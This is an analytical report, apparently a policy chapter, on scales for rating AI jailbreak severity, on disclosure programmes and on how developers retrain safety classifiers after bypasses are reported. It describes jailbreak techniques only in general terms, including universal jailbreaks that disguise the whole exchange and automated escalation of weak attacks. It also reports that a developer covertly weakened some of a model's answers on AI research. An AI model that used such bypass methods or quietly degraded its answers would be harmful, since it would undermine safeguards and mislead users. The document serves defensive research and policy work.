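A single form makes reporting easier, but it creates more work for the people who read the reports. Participants at a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026) said AI-assisted discovery was already adding work at every stage of handling software flaws, from triage to repair. They also stressed that more vulnerabilities don't automatically mean more risk. A developer who receives many reports needs a way to decide which to read first.

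### Anthropic's severity scale

For software, CVSS helps with that decision. AI developers had nothing similar when the US government restricted Fable 5 over a jailbreak whose seriousness the two sides judged very differently. In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, developed with its Project Glasswing partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The programme gives selected organisations Anthropic's strongest models to use in defending software.

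The scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, with low, medium and high in between. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. To find the level, an assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a human expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
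- **Breadth** is how many distinct targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, once the attacker knows it.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets full marks, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, gets 0.

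Capability gain and ease of weaponization are easy to confuse because both involve expertise, the first in hacking and the second in handling language models. A jailbreak might produce work that impresses a professional hacker but take a very skilled prompter to reproduce. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain. If the output contains fifty supposed flaws and only two are real, the attacker still needs an expert to pick out the real ones.

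The assessor adds up the four scores, and the total determines the level, unless the capability gain is 0. In that case the scoring stops and the finding is informational, no matter how broad or easy the technique is. Anthropic may raise a computed level if the score seems to understate the risk, but may not lower it. Reasons for raising it include a weakness that will take a long time to fix, a jailbreak that becomes worse in combination with others, and a single output that is dangerous in itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software.

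The floor prevents a manager from overruling an inconvenient result at the end, but it gives much less protection against low scores at the beginning, where the developer still judges its own product. The most important judgement is whether the capability gain is zero, because a zero ends the assessment. This was also the main point of dispute over Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who support the scale, want an independent expert to hear testers' appeals, and want published statistics to include any decision to override that expert.

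### Why the same output can score differently

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with the example of someone jailbreaking a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in a very common piece of Java software that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. In December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have given attackers something extremely valuable. Today every scanner detects it, so the model gives attackers nothing they couldn't already get without it. The capability gain is therefore zero, and the finding is CJS-0.

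A rating therefore needs a date, and it applies only to the model tested. If a developer puts the same filter in front of a more capable model, a technique that was harmless before may give access to something new, so reports rated informational are still worth keeping.

When Anthropic compares a finding with the tools attackers already have, it counts widely available weaker AI models among those tools, but doesn't say whether this includes what the models will do once jailbroken. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) warns that an attacker refused by one model can go to another. If jailbroken models count, a hole in a well-guarded model gets a lower score because a competitor's filter is poor. That score may accurately reflect the harm one more hole would add, but if every developer rated its own holes this way, none would have much reason to fix them quickly.

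Discoverability has a similar problem. A jailbreak scores lower while its finder keeps it secret, so a non-disclosure agreement makes the finding look less serious and publication makes it look more serious. The score is a reasonable description of the immediate danger but a risky guide to how fast to act, because someone else may find the same technique independently, as curl's many duplicate reports suggest.

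### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. It too is for jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that an assessor scores four components from 0 to 3, and that the framework covers both how severe the consequences could be and how likely they are. Capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rating. As in Anthropic's draft, the assessor measures it against a baseline that moves as other tools improve.

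The components are close relatives of Anthropic's axes:

| | Anthropic's draft, July 2026 | Frontier Model Forum 1.0, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain | Capability gain |
| How far the gain extends | Breadth of capability gain | Capability scope |
| Effort needed to use it | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment |
| Effort needed to find it | Discoverability | Ease of discovery |
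| Role of capability gain | A score of 0 ends the assessment | Sets a floor and a ceiling |
| Scope for judgement | Assessor may raise the level but not lower it | Capability gain limits the rating in both directions |

The ceiling and floor deal with a problem with simply adding up scores. Suppose an assessor added up four components, each scored from 0 to 3. A jailbreak that gave attackers very little new capability (1) but was broad, easy to use and already public (3 each) would total 10. One that gave them an extraordinary new capability (3) but was narrow, awkward to use and hard to find (1 each) would total only 6. Most people would want to hear about the second jailbreak first. Using capability gain to set upper and lower limits on the rating stops the other three components from raising it too far when the gain is trivial or lowering it too far when the gain is serious.

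Anthropic's draft protects against this only when the gain is zero. For any larger gain, the protection depends on someone using the power to raise the level. The Forum's rule is better in this respect because it doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to challenge their employer. But it makes the rating depend even more on capability gain, the component that developers and outsiders are most likely to dispute.

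The Forum's wider membership matters at least as much as how scores are calculated. Anthropic's scale was one company's draft, even with partners. A shared framework could let OpenAI and Google describe a finding to each other, or to a government, in the same terms. No one yet knows whether different assessors would give the same jailbreak the same score. Kumari reports that the Forum plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks and has asked for public comments by 21 December 2026.

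### Other ways to rate a bypass

Some scales leave capability gain out. The bounty firm 0DIN, which also cites CVSS as its inspiration in 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly*, rates jailbreaks from 0 to 10 by how widely they work and how fully the model answers. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a worked example that implies this formula:

score = 10 × (0.25 × share of vendors affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.30 × share of subjects it can be adapted to + 0.30 × fidelity of the answers)

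A jailbreak scores 6.95 if it works on three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, and the answers it produces are 80% complete. Working on another company's model adds more to the score than working on another model from the same company, so testers score higher by showing that a weakness is common to the industry.

The formula measures how badly the filters failed, which is useful to a firm that sells tests of filters, but not how much damage the failure could do, so it gives odd results at the extremes. A technique that worked on everything would score 10 even if the answers were all in an encyclopedia, though Anthropic would call it informational. A technique that worked on only one of the ten models and one subject would score 3.65 with perfect answers, even if that subject were the most dangerous one.

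*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggests four axes for the US government to use in rating jailbreaks. Three resemble Anthropic's: how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, how dangerous the content is, and how many people could obtain the method. The fourth is depth, or whether the jailbreak works for one question, for a whole conversation, or for an AI agent carrying out a long task. Depth is a useful addition because real attacks take many steps, and a jailbreak that fails after one answer helps an attacker much less.

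### Whether these scales suit hate speech and sexual content

A cyber scale would probably give a bypass of a hate speech filter a capability gain of zero, because almost anybody can write a racist insult without a model's help. Under Anthropic's rules the assessment would end there, whether the bypass let one insult through or let an organised group flood a minority's forum for a week.

SecurityBrief UK describes a severe technique in Anthropic's framework as one that gives attackers more than they could easily get elsewhere, or that lets them carry out a harmful cyber task with much less skill, time or money. An assessor could try to stretch that definition to cover a model that wrote thousands of personalised threats in an hour, because it would save an abuser time. The definition fits a bypass of a social platform's moderation less well, because the abuser often has the text already and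 uses the bypass to reach an audience.

Sexual images show the problem more clearly. A generator that makes convincing fake nude pictures of a real person gives most users a new ability, but once similar tools are common, the gain over existing tools falls to zero, as it did with Log4Shell. That makes sense for a software flaw that everyone can find and patch, but not for fake nude pictures, because each new image harms the person in it however many other programs could have made it.

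A scale for this kind of content would need to replace capability gain with the harm of the content itself. It could cover how seriously the content breaks the operator's own rules, whether it targets an identifiable person, how many people would see it before anyone removed it, and how many items an abuser could get through before losing the account. The criteria for breadth, ease of use and ease of discovery could stay much as they are. Operators already have parts of such a scale, such as OpenAI's separate categories for the most severe content and ActiveFence's five-point scale for outputs.

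0DIN's formula is easier to adapt because it doesn't include capability gain. But *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) lists the formula's subjects as drugs, chemical and biological threats, genetic manipulation and copyright, and doesn't include hate speech. Social platforms therefore have no counterpart to the two cyber frameworks.

### Who hears about a finding

Anthropic opened a channel on HackerOne for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 when the model returned in July 2026. Anyone can use it without signing a non-disclosure agreement. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, researchers may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. They also say the channel is unpaid, although the blog El lado del mal called it a bounty. They note that Anthropic itself has argued that a malicious researcher may prefer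 to sell a jailbreak on the black market if no legitimate channel pays well.

These terms are far more open than those of Anthropic's biology bounty. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure on the company to show the government a credible process for cyber jailbreaks. That is probably part of the reason, but security researchers also have decades of experience publishing software flaws safely, and defenders can use a published flaw to protect themselves. Publishing a working answer about a pathogen has no equivalent benefit.

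Anthropic also announced a round-the-clock team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports. It promised to start deploying preliminary countermeasures immediately after confirming a jailbreak of the most severe class, such as one attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks. It made no such promise for the lower levels.

Anthropic promised to notify "appropriate government counterparts" of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to take part in the software vulnerability clearinghouse created by the June executive order. The company set no deadline for notice and didn't define "significant". It could define the term using a severity scale, for example by committing to report anything rated CJS-3 or above, but it has not done so.

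CNAS would give the government a larger role. It wants CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) to receive reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, try it on models from across the industry, rate it and authorise its publication. A government body could get every developer's permission for these tests, which individual researchers can't. Putting the NSA in charge of publication is more questionable, because the agency also spies on foreign computer systems and might sometimes prefer that a flaw it can use stay unfixed. Anthropic quotes the US government's stated view that responsibly disclosing a new vulnerability is in the national interest in "the vast majority of cases", which leaves room for exceptions.

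Developers can also share information about jailbreaks with one another under an agreement that the Frontier Model Forum brokered for its members, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. How much they use the agreement isn't public, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask them to publish that. Such sharing could partly make up for bounty terms that may prevent testers from warning other companies themselves.

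### How long findings stay secret

Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If twenty organisations receive the full details of a jailbreak and each independently has a 2% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is about 33%. These numbers are invented, but the risk they illustrate is why even people who favour sharing want to limit what is shared. Another developer needs enough detail to test its own filter. A regulator may need only the severity, the products affected and the date, and the public needs even less.

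Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that non-disclosure agreements keep covering harmful answers and complete prompts, but allow researchers to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and to tell governments and other affected developers before then. Later, an independent clearinghouse would receive and grade reports, notify all affected companies at the same time under a limited embargo, and pay testers from a fund that developers contribute to. Gleave's organisation does similar work and could presumably benefit, but the proposal closely follows what CERT/CC has long done for software.

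Too much secrecy can also cause leaks. Some jailbreakers publish on X instead of signing an agreement that would silence them indefinitely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Moussouris, who asks why anyone would accept such terms just to tell a company about its own faults, perhaps without pay. Testers have much more reason to wait if they can expect to publish in three months than if they can never publish.

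A fixed period before publication works well for a bypass that the developer can block, or one that adds less capability as other tools catch up, but it works badly for a technique that still yields dangerous answers when the period ends. In that case, a short notice that leaves out the prompt would be safer than full publication and would still put some pressure on the developer.

Very little is known about how long findings stay secret. Anthropic's biology bounty and OpenAI's private programme set no date on which testers may speak, and the Fable 5 channel leaves the timing to be agreed. Barton-Cooper's jailbreak of SpaceXAI's model is one of the few cases with public dates. Ten months after reporting the jailbreak, he had disclosed that it existed but not how it worked, and the company had still not replied to him personally. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the clearinghouse to publish how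 many jailbreaks each model has had, how severe they were and how long each took to fix, which would at least show whether flaws are being repaired while they are kept secret.

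## How developers turn a report into a fix

Developers can fix some flaws in AI products quickly. When CAISI's testers found a way to take remote control of a user's session with OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. The attack relied partly on conventional software flaws, which engineers can fix by finding and changing the faulty code. A classifier, however, learns its judgements from examples, so its mistakes seldom have a single location. Developers cannot correct one judgement by hand. They have to train the classifier on new examples and then check what else the training changed.

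### From one bypass to its relatives

The developer has to work out what kind of trick the prompt in a tester's report used, produce many more prompts that use the same trick, and train the classifier to block them all. Blocking only the exact prompt does little good, because an attacker can reword it.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, measured how well this works. They gave the defender one successful example of each of six known jailbreaking techniques. For each technique, a language model wrote 1,000 imitations that kept the example's style but requested other forbidden content. The team added harmless queries and used the combined set to retrain a small classifier that screened prompts for three models. On average, retraining cut the success rate by 99.6% for the same techniques and by 93.6% for variants absent from the training data. Refusals of harmless queries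 hardly rose, because the team reset the classifier's threshold to keep them steady.

Those two percentages mean that, of every 1,000 attacks that used to work, about 4 would still work if the attacker kept to the old technique, and about 64 if the attacker switched to a variant. Peng and colleagues also tried simple text-matching rules. These cut the success of the original techniques more than fifteenfold after a single example, but they worked much less well against variants.

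Real attackers would probably do better than this experiment suggests. The team chose its variants in advance, but an attacker would keep looking for one that got past the new classifier. The method also depends on somebody noticing the bypass, which is one reason to commission tests.

Once the new examples are ready, the developer can retrain the existing classifier or add a second one. A second classifier leaves the first one's decisions unchanged but adds its own false positives. If each wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless requests, with no overlap, together they block 0.2%.

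Some attacks require developers to restructure their safeguards, because more training examples can't help a classifier that never receives the part of the conversation that reveals the attack. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several rounds of government testing of the company's Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses individually, but it restructured the safeguards in response to a universal jailbreak that disguised the whole exchange.

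Training also shifts the classifier's scores, so the developer has to set the threshold again. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their input and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding fixed limits on false positives. For example, the classifiers were allowed to raise the refusal rate by at most half a percentage point on longer conversations from a public collection of real chats.

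The last step is to check the fix on old bypasses and on harmless traffic. Old bypasses are a weak test if the classifier has trained on them, so Cunningham and colleagues tested some of their designs on about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose work was not in the training data. For harmless traffic, they ran their final system for a month in a shadow deployment, where it scored real requests without blocking any. They also recommend testing the whole product, because a fault in the surrounding software can make even a perfect classifier ineffective.

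### The replacement classifier for Fable 5

Anthropic did this under unusual pressure in June 2026, when the export controls had taken Claude Fable 5 off the market. Over about two weeks, it reviewed Amazon's report with the government and Amazon, and trained a classifier to block the behaviour the report described. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may provide information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

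The 99% is the share of attempts with one known technique that the filter stops, not the share of all cyberattacks or all jailbreaks. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts it made, or whether it repeated Amazon's prompts or wrote new ones in the same style. To show a block rate above 99% with 95% confidence, it would have needed about 300 attempts if the filter blocked them all, and more if any got through.

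Anthropic gives no figure for variants either. In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, variants of the original technique survived a repair 16 times as often as copies of it did. That ratio can't be applied directly to Fable 5, which has a different filter and a different kind of bypass, but it is a good reason not to assume that the 99% figure holds for an attacker who has read about the repair and changed approach.

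Anthropic admits that the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but does not say by how much. This was hard to avoid because Amazon's researchers had presented their request as the kind of defensive work that programmers regularly ask for.

Two months later Anthropic made the opposite kind of fix to Fable 5's biology filter, which was blocking far too much. It rewrote the rules that define forbidden and permitted content, describing the permitted uses in more detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then produced new training data from those rules and retrained the classifier. This took several weeks. Most everyday health and educational questions now get through, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model.

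Developers can resolve individual complaints faster. The day after launch, a writer at Understanding AI found that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade to the weaker model. By the time the article appeared, the question got a normal answer. The filter evidently still had broader problems, since the general repair didn't come until August.

In both cases Anthropic published a figure only for the error it had reduced, not for the one it might have increased. In June it reported the block rate but not the extra false positives. In August it reported that diversions to a weaker model had fallen by about 85%, and said only that the classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. With only one of the two error figures, an outsider can't tell whether a filter has improved or just become stricter or looser.

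### What better filtering costs

Fuller figures are available for Anthropic's two generations of Constitutional Classifiers. The first generation dates from early 2025 and has since been superseded. In automated tests on chemical weapons, it cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. It also made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and took 23.7% more computing power to run. Sharma and colleagues found that false positives rose more noticeably for questions about chemistry.

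The second generation, published in January 2026, refuses 0.05% of ordinary requests and adds about 1% to computing costs, according to Anthropic. The company gives no block rate on the same automated test, so the evidence that the newer system is also more secure comes mainly from its bounties. Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs, starting with their own version of the older one:

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Ordinary requests refused, per million |
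|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 730 |
| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 150 | 380 |
| Two-stage version of the same | 27.8 | 360 |
| Final production system | 3.5 | 500 |

Reading the whole exchange closed a gap that testers had exploited, but it made the filter half as expensive again. The saving came from working in stages. In the two-stage version, a first classifier checks everything at about a third of the cost of the second, which checks only the 10% or so of traffic that the first finds suspicious. If running the second classifier on everything costs 1, the two together cost

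1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

The first stage accounts for more than three-quarters of that compute, so the team replaced it with a probe, a simple formula that computes a score from numbers the guarded model has already produced while writing its answer. For a medium-sized open model, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Because the probe adds almost no compute and passed only about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, total compute fell from 0.43 to roughly 0.055, about an eighth of its previous level. This matches the drop from 27.8 to 3.5 in the table.

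Escalation that takes little compute also reduces unnecessary refusals, because the system checks a suspicious request again before refusing it. The probe and the separate classifier tend to make different mistakes, so averaging their scores works better than using either alone. Used alone, however, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

Anthropic's comparison probably overstates the progress on refusals. The company describes the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but when Cunningham and colleagues built their version of the older design, it refused only 0.073%. From that rate, the drop is about a third. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two versions before it. The 0.38% figure represents about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

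The cost percentages aren't strictly comparable either. The 23.7% is relative to the cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 1% to that of Claude Opus 4, and the same filter adds a smaller percentage to the cost of a more expensive model. Still, the table shows a large saving from one filter to the next. None of these figures applies to Fable 5, which launched with much broader filters.

### Stopgaps while a fix is prepared

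Retraining takes days or weeks, and how much the developer has to do in the meantime depends on how severe the bypass is. The mildest measure is to ban the accounts using it. That stops those users until they open new accounts, but anyone else who knows the technique can still use it.

The developer can also search stored conversations for misuse, using checks that are too slow to run before each answer. Anthropic lists this among Fable 5's defences. The developer can use the results to identify who used a bypass and to collect real examples for the repair. This works best against projects that need many answers over a long time.

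Rerouting, in which a weaker model answers suspicious requests, does more to prevent harm. A developer can reroute a very broad range of requests at short notice because the harmless ones still get a reply. Anthropic says it released Fable 5 weeks or months sooner by rerouting almost all biology requests instead of waiting for a precise filter. But this stopgap lasted two months, and a company may not hurry to replace a stopgap while its product is selling well.

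A hidden restriction can also serve as a stopgap. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic explained why it had at first covertly weakened some of Fable 5's answers about AI research. It said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because users can probe it, so it has to be robust, whereas an invisible one could be narrower and ready sooner. Anthropic apologised and called this the wrong tradeoff. The reasoning is sound but incomplete, because hiding a filter limits what commissioned testers can learn about it as well as what attackers can.

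Withdrawing the product is the only stopgap that reliably stops a bypass, but it also stops every other use of the product. Fable 5 was unavailable for nearly three weeks, including to people who used it to find and repair flaws in their own software. That was a lot of disruption for a bypass that Anthropic considered minor, but withdrawal would be much easier to justify for a universal jailbreak in biology.

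### Whether repairs add up

Optimists and pessimists both accept that some bypass always remains. They disagree about whether repeated repairs make the next one harder to find.

AISI's experts now need far longer to find a universal jailbreak, which is the optimists' best evidence. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* puts the increase at roughly 40-fold between model generations. Davies adds that the weaker of the two models he compared was broken by a public attack his team already knew. Blocking published attacks is therefore worthwhile, because it stops people who can't invent their own. But these were two different models, released six months apart, so the comparison can't show how much any particular fix contributed.

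Davies says that whenever defenders made progress, his team built more sophisticated attacks, and that a solution is still a long way off. Government testers have used an automated system to turn a weak jailbreak of Anthropic's classifiers into an effective universal one, which suggests that a partial repair can leave attackers with a useful starting point. Peng and colleagues note that in image recognition, a decade of research and thousands of papers on resisting attacks have brought only limited progress.

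There is also a theoretical argument that another bypass will always exist. CybersecAsia's *New AI jailbreak techniques expose limits of safety defenses, prompt industry response* reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has presented a formal claim that no finite set of safeguards can guarantee protection against an adversary who adapts. Even if he is right, the next bypass could be hard to find, and a developer would benefit greatly if finding it took a year.

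The objection that fixes can block lawful users is harder to answer. A developer can make almost any filter more secure by blocking more, so making attacks harder is progress only if the filter refuses harmless requests about as often as before. The second generation of Constitutional Classifiers seems to meet this standard. The June repair of Fable 5 may not, but nobody outside the company can tell without a false positive rate.

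Anthropic's tests of four successive systems are the closest thing to a series, and their results are mixed. Testers found fewer serious vulnerabilities per query overall, but they took less time on average to find one in the two-stage system (33 hours) than in the version before it. Anthropic changed the test protocol between those two versions, so the shorter time doesn't show that the filter had become weaker.

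Testing one system before and after each repair, with the same model behind the filter, would give better evidence. Each round would need new testers of similar skill, with the same tools and budget, who know what the developer has changed. Some of them should also attack the old version, to separate improvements in the filter from improvements in the attackers. Suppose a bypass took 30 hours to find before a repair, and new testers need 40 hours a year later. If those testers can break the old version in 10 hours, the repair has made their work four times as long, even though the recorded time rose by only a third.

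The developer would also have to publish how often the system refused harmless requests in each round, and have testers try related subjects in case the gap had moved there. The optimists would be right about that system if the cost of an attack kept rising while these refusals stayed level. If the cost fell back to its old level as soon as testers had studied each repair, or rose only when refusals did, that would support the pessimists. FAR.AI could provide part of this evidence by repeating its estimates of attack costs in dollars on successive versions of the same filter.

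Social platforms disclose much less about repairs to their own filters. Shukla and colleagues told Twitch what its AutoMod filter was missing, but their published audit covers only the filter before any repair. Repeating the audit with the same messages, and then with newly altered spellings and new harmless messages, would show whether Twitch had fixed anything and whose harmless messages, if any, the filter now blocked. A platform with a better classifier could also run it over posts that are already up and report how many the old one missed.
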